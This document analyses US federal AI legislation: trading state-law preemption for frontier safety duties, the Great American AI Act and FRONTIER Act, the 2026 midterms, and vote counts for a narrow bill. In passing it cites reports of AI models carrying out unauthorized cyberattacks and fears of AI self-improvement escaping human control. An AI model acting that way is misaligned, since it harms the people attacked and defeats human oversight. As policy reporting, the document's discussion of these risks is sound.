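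The administration had already used export controls to take two models offline, without a law designed for the purpose. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary statute on judicial review, so a company in Anthropic's position has less chance of a hearing than it would under H.R. 9917. But the bill wouldn't repeal the export-control power, so an administration could still use it to avoid the bill's procedure.

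## Federal safety duties in exchange for overriding state law

Technology companies and the White House want Congress to override state AI laws, and safety advocates want Congress to put duties on frontier developers. Neither side has had the votes to succeed alone, so most of the larger federal proposals have offered some of both since the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state laws in July 2025. A company might accept federal audits if it no longer had to deal with fifty state legislatures, and an advocate might give up California's law for a stricter national law.

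The exchange is riskier for safety advocates than for supporters of preemption. Preemption can block state laws from the day it takes effect, but federal duties depend on officials to write rules, hire staff and go to court. Advocates would be giving up existing state laws for duties that a later administration might not enforce.

### Arguments for one national rule

Supporters of a single federal rule usually begin with the number of state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025 and 131 that they enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Very few of these concern catastrophic risk. Only California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier safety, and New York took much of its wording from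 California. A company can handle some of the remaining differences, such as incident-reporting deadlines, by meeting the stricter rule everywhere.

Supporters then argue that complying with so many laws is expensive. President Trump wrote in his December order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that a patchwork of state rules makes compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". That complaint is fair for some laws. As the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan notes in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), California's AB 2013, which requires developers to post summaries of their training data, has no size threshold, so it also covers startups and open-source projects. But California and New York reserve their heavier frontier safety duties for companies with revenue above $500 million.

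CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this, or 94 percent, is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers state AI laws in general, and a rule about how OpenAI reports a security breach probably has little effect on how soon other businesses adopt AI.

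A better argument for overriding state law is about who should decide. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of recommendations to Congress, called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security. A developer can't easily train one model for California and another for Texas, so a strict law in one large state shapes products used across the country, including by people who can't vote in that state. Federal agencies also know things about weapons that state regulators don't.

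A demanding federal law that barred states from setting stricter rules would satisfy every one of these arguments, so they leave open how strict the national rule should be. The White House also says the standard should be "minimally burdensome", which safety advocates reject.

### Arguments for state authority

Defenders of state authority point to Congress's inaction. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said state lawmakers had been "a backstop for tech accountability" while Congress stalled, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). He is right about catastrophic risk, since three states have passed laws on it and Congress has passed none.

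They also argue that a ceiling would lock in the rules while the technology keeps changing. Most state legislatures meet every year and can amend an outdated law, but Congress seldom returns to a subject soon after legislating on it. If a new kind of danger appeared in 2029, a state under a ceiling might be able to do little except ask Congress for help.

Another reason to keep the states involved is that a state attorney general can sue a company the administration would prefer to leave alone. Congress could preserve some of this protection by letting states enforce the federal rules. The June 2026 draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan did so, but it also let the federal government freeze a state's lawsuit by filing its own, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

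State legislators also worry about what courts would do with a preemption clause. On 16 June, 203 of them from 42 states wrote that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The fear is reasonable, because a chatbot company could argue that a child-safety law really regulates how developers build models. Even if the company lost, the case might delay the law for years.

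These arguments don't help the Texans, who would have to live with California's law even if it were bad. States can reduce the problem by coordinating. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who co-chairs a national task force of state lawmakers on AI, said of the worry about a patchwork of state laws, "that's why we're coming together". New York borrowed from California, which shows that coordination can work, but the next state is free to write something completely different.

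### The defense bill of late 2025

In November 2025 Trump urged Congress to put a federal standard in the annual defense bill or pass it separately, as Fisher Phillips' *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws* recounts. His AI adviser, David Sacks, led the effort with Steve Scalise, the House majority leader. They mainly wanted to stop regulation in New York and California, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025).

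Meta, OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had argued for a federal standard that would override state laws. Some of the proposals would have replaced state rules with a narrow set of federal ones, according to Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). This early version of the bargain was a poor one for safety advocates.

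Members of the defense committees in both chambers resisted adding preemption to the defense bill. Senate Majority Leader John Thune said, "Both sides are kind of dug in." On 2 December Scalise gave up, saying the bill "wasn't the best place" for it. Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) reported that Democrats and several Republican lawmakers and governors had fiercely opposed the idea. MacKenzie, in *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, credited the defeat to a coalition of parents, unions, faith leaders and state lawmakers. But MacKenzie was writing for ARI, which had opposed the measure, and the committees' reluctance to endanger their own bill may have mattered just as much.

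### The order of 11 December 2025

Trump was already planning what he called a "ONE RULE" executive order when negotiators published the defense bill without the provision, according to StateScoop's *State AI law moratorium omitted from 2026 defense bill*. The order gave several agencies a part in opposing state laws:

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
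- The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws.
- States on that list would lose access to part of their federal broadband money, as far as the law allows, and agencies would consider attaching similar conditions to other grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that overrides conflicting state laws.
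- The Federal Trade Commission would explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers.

The order suggested the task force argue that state laws interfere with interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal regulations. Both arguments look weak against California's SB 53. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the pork came from other states. There is also no general federal rule on frontier safety for SB 53 to conflict with. The FCC could try to write one, but it would have to show that Congress gave a communications regulator power over AI models.

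Trump also told the commerce secretary to look for state laws that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. This could be a more serious threat. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they handle categories such as hate speech. A safety framework about pathogens and stolen model weights is less political, so SB 53 might well survive. If it didn't, the FRONTIER Act could be vulnerable too, because it requires much the same disclosures and the First Amendment also limits federal law.

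If the administration could defeat state laws in court, developers would have no reason to accept federal duties in return for preemption. California's law was still in force a year after the order, so developers still need Congress to override it.

The administration had more success with Utah's legislature. Fiefia had introduced HB 286, which, like SB 53, required a public safety plan from large developers and set a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. It also required a child protection plan for popular chatbots. A state House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate Republicans that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the state Senate. In June Fiefia won a primary against a sitting Republican senator with 69.5 percent of the vote, which suggests that sponsoring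 the bill didn't ruin him politically, though a single primary is weak evidence.

### What the White House offered in March 2026

The December order called for a legislative recommendation, and the White House published one on 20 March. It asked Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens" and wrote, "States should not be permitted to regulate AI development." Under the proposal, states also could not penalize a developer when someone else used its model to break the law. They would keep their general laws, including those on fraud and child protection, and their control over zoning and their own use of AI.

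In return, the White House proposed age checks and other protections for children, a safeguard against higher electricity bills, and possible federal rights against digital copies of a person's voice or likeness. These offers were sensible because parents, artists and their allies had helped defeat the moratorium in 2025.

The White House offered almost nothing to people worried about catastrophe. It recommended that national security agencies have the expertise to understand frontier models and plan for any dangers, in consultation with developers. It proposed no safety duty for developers and asked Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". Under the July FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce would write rules for frontier developers, which comes very close to what the White House had ruled out.

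The right-leaning R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* praised the White House plan for declining to create a new regulator. Representative Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, called the plan "Written by Big Tech, for Big Tech", Common Dreams reported. Senator Blackburn's draft bill would require more of companies than the plan does in return for a single federal rulebook. It would impose a duty of care on AI developers and phase out Section 230, the law that generally shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

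### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Trahan released their draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026 with two more members from each party. It was the first of these attempts to offer safety advocates a lot. It would have protected whistleblowers and given large developers duties much like those in the later FRONTIER Act. In exchange, Congress would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still have regulated how people deploy and use models, and victims could still have sued under ordinary product liability law.

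Trahan's office said that the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois and "preempt" AB 2013 and part of a California law on watermarking AI-generated content. But Roll Call noted that the draft did not distinguish between the two. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could preempt all three frontier laws, while the Washington Examiner reported that it would not override the Illinois measure. These conflicting readings support the state legislators' worry about litigation.

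The three-year limit on preemption was meant to force Congress to revisit the subject. Trahan's office described an end date only for the preemption, so if Congress had then done nothing, developers would apparently have faced both the federal duties and the revived state laws. Those terms favor safety advocates, who would get a lasting gain for a temporary concession, but companies would lobby hard to extend the preemption, and AI could change a great deal in three years.

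Opposition came from nearly every direction:

- **Safety groups.** Carson called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the floor set by the states into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the licensed auditors but thought states should continue to lead.
- **Consumer groups.** Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft traded away state protections "for nothing in return". J.B. Branch of Public Citizen said that without federal staff to enforce them, the duties were "just words on paper".
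- **Unions.** The leaders of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union gave a joint "hard no" and called the draft a giveaway to the AI industry.
- **Industry.** NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected that the "aggressive auditing regime" could expose trade secrets.
- **Conservatives.** Representative Chip Roy of Texas called federal preemption a "non-starter".

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that the party was divided between members who wanted a compromise and those who wanted sweeping regulation.

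Haworth's phrase "nothing in return" is unfair, because the draft included audits and fines of up to $1 million a day. Branch's complaint is more serious, because preemption would have taken effect even if Congress never funded enforcement. NetChoice's objection also shows that some companies wanted preemption without the duties offered in exchange.

### From a ceiling to a floor

Trahan said on 9 June that she was open to changes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, places a much narrower limit on state law. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. A court might read "new" as exempting existing laws, but the Office of Rep. Trahan names the California,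 New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets.

The narrower clause won over some critics of the June draft. But Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still overrode state safeguards. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, one of the bill's supporters asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Otherwise, state duties might lapse months before the under secretary had to finish the minimum requirements for safety frameworks.

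Narrowing the preemption of state law also made it less valuable to the industry. Of the three laws that Trahan's office named, only California's had been enacted when CCIA counted 131 new state AI laws in November 2025. A company that mainly dislikes state rules on chatbots, bias or training data would get little from the July bill.

On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. This standard would be easy to apply to deadlines. If Congress required incident reports within 72 hours and a state required them within 24, the state's deadline would still apply.

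Other comparisons would be harder. If a state made companies publish full details of every incident within a day, the public would learn more, but attackers might too. Courts would have to decide whether such a law was "more protective". Trahan's office had published only a summary of the revision by 29 November, so it isn't clear how the text would guide courts.

A floor might still bring some uniformity. A strong federal law would give other states less reason to write their own, and California and New York can already choose to accept a federal incident report in place of a state one. But companies would depend on the states' restraint, which the industry wants to avoid. That may be why Obernolte has not formally signed on to the revision.

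### Where a deal could lie

The table ranks four possible outcomes for each group, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). An asterisk marks a ranking inferred from a group's statements or conduct.

| | No federal law | Weak duties with a ceiling | Strong duties with a ceiling | Strong duties with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House | 2* | 1 | 3* | 4* |
| Large developers | 3* | 1* | 2* | 4* |
| Safety advocates | 2 or 3* | 4* | 2 or 3* | 1 |
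| State officials | 2* | 4* | 3* | 1* |

The White House's first choice follows directly from its request for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Its other rankings are less certain because they rest on the assumption that it dislikes new federal regulation more than it dislikes state laws. The evidence for this assumption is that it opposes a new rulemaking body and that Trump promised in September not to support guardrails on AI.

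Large developers don't all agree. Microsoft and Meta wanted the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, and Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI's call for mandatory national requirements and the companies' long campaign for a single standard suggest that developers' second choice is strong federal duties that override state law. That would probably change if "strong duties" meant government approval before every release.

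Safety advocates want binding federal standards, as their September letter to Senate leaders shows, and most want states to remain free to go further. They disagree about whether to accept a strong federal law that would stop states from doing so. Carson opposed one in June, while some other groups praised the July bill. The 203 state legislators opposed the June limit on state laws even though it came with audits, so they seem to prefer no federal law to that kind of bargain. Governor Pritzker's call for Congress to pass legislation like Illinois's suggests that state officials would welcome a federal minimum, though he can't speak for all of them.

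No outcome in the table is better than "no federal law" for all four groups, which largely explains why no such law exists. A strong law with a narrow ceiling comes closest to a compromise, but Congress would have to make it safer for the states and their allies. It could delay preemption until the federal rules were in force, and let state laws revive if the responsible office lost its funding or missed its deadlines. That would answer Branch's objection, because a federal law that wasn't implemented would no longer displace state laws. Congress could also stop the federal government from freezing state lawsuits.

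Congress could also override state law on paperwork only, with one incident form, one deadline and one registration for the whole country. For audits and safeguards, it would set minimum standards that states could exceed. Much of the industry's complaint about a patchwork of state laws concerns duplicated compliance work, which this would reduce. Companies whose real objection is to the audits would still oppose it.

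Each new state law makes federal preemption more valuable to developers, who may then accept stronger federal duties in exchange. It also adds to the state protections that safety advocates would give up, so they lose more if the federal duties go unenforced.

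## The chances of a narrow bill in the next Congress

Any exchange of federal duties for preemption will have to get through a Congress that Democrats control from January 2027. Mary Peltola's win in Alaska gave them their 56th Senate seat, counting two independents who sit with the party, according to Talking Points Memo's *Democrats Get to 56 in the Senate* (2026). *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* (Lee, 2026) reported that they had won 260 House seats by 4 December, the largest majority for either party since the 1990 elections. Two Louisiana seats will be decided in runoffs on 12 December (Skinner, 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*).

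Democrats will now decide which bills get hearings and votes. Senator Cantwell is in line to replace Senator Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee. Roll Call reported in September that she opposed a light-touch approach and opposed overriding state law if the federal standard was too weak.

The next Congress ends in January 2029, 17 days before Trump's term does, so nearly every bill it passes will go to him. Before the election, he said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

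### How far AI mattered in the election

In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026). But Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that in his firm's polling AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 percent, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

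Both results could be right, because a voter can have several major factors and Cygnal seems to have asked only for the main one. Someone who voted mostly over prices, and who blamed a data center for part of the electricity bill, could truthfully tell NBC that AI was a major factor and tell Cygnal that the main one was the cost of living. NBC also asked about AI and data centers together, so its figure includes both people who fear rogue agents and people who object to data center construction nearby.

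The second group was probably much larger. In the same NBC poll, 76 percent opposed a new data center in their community, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that large majorities opposed local construction. Mills reported that opponents of data center development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests that day. Democrats who took hard-line positions on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) even claimed that a majority of voters considered data centers a top issue, which is hard to reconcile with Cygnal's 1 percent.

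Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) looked at the candidates instead, using the magazine's ratings of every member of Congress on a scale from AI skeptic to AI booster. Of the 15 House Republicans it listed as defeated, 13 were boosters. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Republicans who kept their seats may have been boosters nearly as often. The list was also incomplete, since Newsweek had only 15 names the morning after the election and Democrats went on to gain at least 45 seats.

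### What the industry's money bought

The AI industry's best-known political fund, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. It supports candidates who want light federal rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who want safeguards.

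*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that groups favoring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. The clearest example is Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican who received $4.5 million in AI money and lost to Annie Andrews. Newsweek reported that Andrews's ads called Graham "Data Center Darline" and accused her of caring more about the president's data center than about living costs.

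Well-funded candidates lose for many reasons in an election this lopsided, so the results don't prove that AI money hurt anyone or that the safety groups' money helped. But a political fund gets much of its influence from members' worry about what it could do to them, and after November a member who votes for an AI safety bill has less reason to worry.

### Support for regulation and support for catastrophic-risk rules

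Americans want more regulation of AI. Hickok and Rotenberg cite Pew surveys in which the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in June 2026. In a Quinnipiac poll, 91 percent said the country should establish safety guardrails for AI, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Giella reported that the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said 81 percent of voters in its own poll shortly before the election wanted candidates who support AI safety.

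A person could give any of these answers while thinking about scams or about children using chatbots. "Safety guardrails" might mean a licensed auditor for OpenAI or an age check on a companion app. Cygnal's respondents wanted Democrats to crack down on AI companies and data centers, but also on health insurers and drug companies, which suggests a general anger at big business. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI" and felt that the world was slipping out of their control.

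So the election gives Democrats a good reason to pass some AI legislation but a much weaker reason to pass a narrow bill, since a senator who wanted to please these voters could start with what they pay for electricity.

Newsweek's scorecard shows why a narrow bill might still be easier to pass. The parties are far apart on data centers, where Republicans average 3.64 on the five-point scale and Democrats 1.97, but their averages are close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security. Data centers are also the part of AI policy voters care about most. Catastrophic risk, which few voters seem to have had in mind, divides the parties less. However, close averages can hide large disagreements within each party, and the scores draw partly on public statements, which commit politicians to less than votes do.

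### The vote arithmetic

Senator Hickenlooper wrote on 19 November that Democrats could hold "as many as 56 seats". They reached that number, so it is now the starting point for counting votes. The table assumes that every member votes and that Democrats stay united.

| | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed | Share of Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, ending debate | 60 | 56 | 4 | 9 percent |
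| Senate, overriding a veto | 67 | 56 | 11 | 25 percent |
| House, passing a bill | 218 | 260 to 262 | 0 | 0 |
| House, overriding a veto | 290 | 260 to 262 | 28 to 30 | 16 to 17 percent |

The Senate is the harder chamber in both cases. House leaders could lose 42 Democrats and still pass a bill, but overriding a veto would then take at least 70 Republican votes. In the Senate, if Senators Sanders and Warren, who want a pause on advanced AI, voted against a disclosure bill because it was too weak, Democrats would need 6 Republicans to end debate and 13 to override a veto.

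Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the senators voting, so if three Republicans stayed away, 65 votes would be enough and Democrats would need nine Republicans instead of 11. A Republican who didn't want to oppose Trump openly could therefore help a little by missing the vote. Missing the cloture vote wouldn't help, because ending debate takes 60 votes in a full Senate however many senators turn up.

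Democrats could also vote by simple majority to abolish the filibuster for legislation. They would then no longer need four Republican votes to pass a bill, but they would still need 11 to override a veto. Unless Trump were willing to sign a bill that 41 senators wanted to block, Democrats would give up the filibuster without getting the bill enacted.

### Republicans who might vote for a bill

Five Republicans who will be in the Senate in January have sponsored or worked on relevant bills. Josh Hawley wants mandatory testing, and John Kennedy tried in September to speed up a kill switch bill. Jerry Moran sponsored the Romney group's bill in 2024. John Thune and Ted Cruz spent part of September negotiating a duty of care for AI developers.

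Democrats would need only four of these five Republicans to end debate, but the five have supported quite different things. Hawley would put the Energy Department in charge, Moran's bill would have given that role to the Commerce Department, and Thune and Cruz wanted to override some state laws, which many Democrats oppose. Four of them might well vote for some bill, but it is hard to say which one.

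Overriding a veto would require all five, including the Republican leader in the Senate, and six others to defy Trump. Jim Banks and Tom Cotton have opposed Nvidia over chips, but we can't infer from that how they would vote on audits for OpenAI.

The nine seats Democrats gained probably added fewer than nine votes for a safety bill, because some of the Republicans they replaced might have helped pass one. Thom Tillis and Joni Ernst, who are retiring and whose seats Democrats won, were both open to some safeguards.

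House Republicans who have sponsored safety bills include Nathaniel Moran, Celeste Maloy and Mike Lawler, as well as Jay Obernolte and two colleagues who joined him on the FRONTIER Act. Even if all of them returned in January and voted for the same bill, overriding a veto would require the votes of more than 20 other Republicans.

### The contest between Schumer and Van Hollen

Democrats have been arguing about who should be majority leader and so control the Senate's schedule. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland announced on 12 November that he would challenge Chuck Schumer, who has led the party's senators since 2017. Hickenlooper then asked both men for their plans on AI. He called the next two years an "audition" for Democrats to show voters that they can deliver.

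Van Hollen answered on 23 November with a three-part plan, as Giella (2026) reported in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*. He would bring bipartisan AI bills to the floor, set up a joint committee of both chambers, and use the existing committees to question the industry. The bills would require independent evaluation of leading AI companies and establish liability for developers. He also wants to prohibit AI systems from improving themselves in ways that could let them escape human control, and to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology until 1995.

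Schumer's spokesperson said the senator had worked for months with incoming committee chairs on an AI agenda so that the party could "hit the ground running" in January. The aim is "comprehensive legislation" covering national security, workers and consumers.

A public tally called The 29th Vote, named for the number of votes needed to win, listed 16 senators for Schumer and six for Van Hollen on 23 November. Three more opposed Schumer without naming a preferred candidate, and about 31 had not made their positions clear. The contest was still open on 30 November, when Hickok and Rotenberg published their criticism of Schumer's record.

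Critics blame Chuck Schumer for holding nine "AI Insight Forums" in 2023, where senators met technology executives without the public or the press. They think this secrecy contributed to the failure of the AI bills that followed, because few outsiders understood what the bills would do or why they mattered. Open hearings would have been better. But Republicans controlled the House at the time, and Schumer needed nine Republican votes to end debate in the Senate, which seems enough to explain most of the failure.

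For a narrow bill, the choice of leader may matter less than the fact that both men want to address safety together with jobs, consumer protection or energy costs. A package like that would please Democrats who want to help people with current problems, but it would lose the votes of Republicans who might have supported the safety part alone.

The Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (4 December 2026) that Democrats think AI's rapid growth demands action. The article opens with unauthorized cyberattacks by AI models and the fear that AI might evade human control altogether. These concerns are much closer to the subject of the narrow bills than anything voters told the pollsters.

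### A separate bill

A separate bill would be the simplest way to legislate. Sponsors of the current bills would have to reintroduce them in January. The new chairs could hold hearings in the spring, and the House could pass one without any Republican votes.

The bill that Thune and Amy Klobuchar were working on is an obvious starting point in the Senate, since it already had the Republican leader's support. In September, when its text had not been released, Thune called it the "right approach" but wasn't sure it would get "any traction", according to Roll Call. It built on the pair's earlier bill, which relied largely on companies certifying their own systems against federal standards. Cantwell wants independent testing, so she would probably demand many changes before letting such a bill through her committee.

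Republican leaders weren't in a hurry in September. John Barrasso, Thune's deputy, said he didn't see a solution ready for a vote, and several senators told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch, although the warnings from Anthropic's researchers were only a week old. Cruz asked at the time whether the two parties could agree. Democrats will face the same question in January, because they will control the schedule but won't have 60 votes.

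If Trump vetoed the bill, its supporters could still campaign on it in 2028. This is a temptation for Democrats, because a strong bill that he vetoes may help a candidate more than a weak one that becomes law. But a vetoed bill would do nothing about the models released in the meantime.

### The defense bill

The annual defense bill could carry a safety measure past a veto more easily than any other bill. Trump vetoed ten bills in his first term, and Congress overrode him only on the defense bill for fiscal 2021, which he opposed partly because it left Section 230 in place. The House voted 322 to 87 to override, and the Senate voted 81 to 13. Many Republicans who would not have opposed him over a technology dispute voted against him to save the defense bill.

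From January, Democrats will lead both armed services committees, which will negotiate the defense bill for fiscal 2028. A modest measure, such as a legal basis for the federal testing center or a duty to report serious incidents, would fit well in that bill. A whole regulatory system like the FRONTIER Act would be too large, since the committees have dropped far smaller additions.

The main disadvantage is that the measure might not become law until the end of 2027, and officials would then need months to write any rules.

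Democrats could also use the annual spending bills to give the testing center much more than its current $10 million, and Trump would have to veto a whole spending bill to stop them. They can't easily use these bills to put new duties on companies. The extra money would be a small step, but it would ease the staff shortage that weakens nearly all the proposals.

### A deal with the White House

If Trump agreed to a bill, it would need four Republican senators instead of 11. It would probably get far more than four, since many Republicans would follow him. It is unclear what he would want in return.

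The obvious concession to Trump is to override state laws, but Democrats now have less reason to offer that than they did in June, when they were in the minority. A smaller concession would be to write his September accord with the AI companies into law, which he could claim as his own achievement. Democrats would insist on deadlines and on sending the audits to the government, and he might refuse.

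President Trump doesn't have to like a bill to sign it. In 2017 Congress passed sanctions on Russia by 98 to 2 in the Senate and 419 to 3 in the House. Trump called the bill "seriously flawed" but signed it because a veto would have failed. Sponsors of an AI bill therefore have a reason to seek far more than 60 votes in the Senate, even if they never expect an override vote.

### A committee first

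The Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported on 20 November that Senate Democrats were debating how best to set up guardrails quickly. Hickenlooper had suggested a select committee, a special Senate committee that would work alongside the permanent ones. Van Hollen's proposed joint committee would have members from both chambers.

The Senate can create a select committee by its own resolution, and the two chambers can create a joint committee by concurrent resolution. Neither resolution needs the president's signature, but Senate Republicans could filibuster either one.

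How useful a special committee would be depends on its powers. The existing joint committees study and oversee but don't send bills to the floor. If the new one worked the same way, it could draft a good bill but would then have to hand it to Cantwell's committee. It would also need months to hire staff. The strongest argument for a special committee is that AI bills now fall to a dozen committees whose members mostly know little about the subject, while the strongest objection is that members of Congress could use it as an excuse for passing nothing.

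The permanent committees could begin immediately, and they can issue subpoenas, which the president cannot veto. Sam Altman stayed away from Hawley's September hearing, but a committee could compel him to appear in February. For the first few months, this may be the election's biggest practical effect on frontier developers.

### A light law or a crisis

Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argues that the veto threat could lead to a good result. Members of the new Congress want heavy regulation, the administration wants a light touch, and a law can pass only if it satisfies both. That leaves room for light rules that address the main concerns.

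Cato's argument holds if Trump prefers a light law to no law. If he prefers no law, the veto threat won't produce a bill. Democrats can also refuse a deal, since California's law is in force and New York's and Illinois's soon will be. They would have little reason to accept a light federal law that overrode these state laws, but Trump would have little reason to sign one without that override. The argument works best for measures that leave state law alone and cost companies little, such as the bill to put the testing center into law.

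Other people expect events to change Republican minds. After a string of technology outages in November, Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official, warned that such mostly harmless failures could one day become a disaster, Giella reported. The administration said the outages were unconnected. If an AI system indisputably caused something similar, winning over 11 Republican senators might be much easier.

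The incidents of 2026 led to new bills from both parties and to the administration's demand for incident reports. But the Senate's bipartisan talks stalled in the month when alarm in Congress peaked, and Trump's public position did not change. Passing a bill would probably take an accident that hurt many Americans, and Congress might then write a hurried law about that particular accident. A legislator who expects a crisis to make a law possible should have a good bill ready, and the hearings in 2027 would help with that even if no bill passed that year.

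### Provisions with support in both parties

Government testing has the broadest support. Hawley and Cantwell both want it, the House committee's vote on the testing center was unanimous, and the administration already does some of it. Incident reporting has nearly as much support. It appears in the FRONTIER Act and in Nathaniel Moran's bill, and a Republican administration has demanded it without a statute. Outside audits also have supporters on both sides, including Trump, as long as they stay voluntary.

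A shutdown power has sponsors in both parties, but the Senate blocked Kennedy's attempt to move a kill switch bill quickly. Hawley and Chris Murphy support liability for hacking by AI agents, but the technology companies would fight it harder than a reporting duty. Approval before release and a ban on self-improvement have the least support. The September talks included discussion of letting the government block unsafe models, so Republicans haven't ruled out approval before release, but the senators who have recently proposed a ban on self-improvement are Democrats.

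No forecaster seems to have published odds on these outcomes. As a rough judgment, a law with all the provisions of the FRONTIER Act has perhaps one chance in twenty of passing over Trump's opposition before January 2029. It might have one chance in six of passing with his consent, most likely in a weaker form. A small measure on testing or incident reporting, attached to a defense bill, has about an even chance of passing. A serious accident would raise all three figures, and they would fall if Democrats decided to put everything about AI into one large bill.
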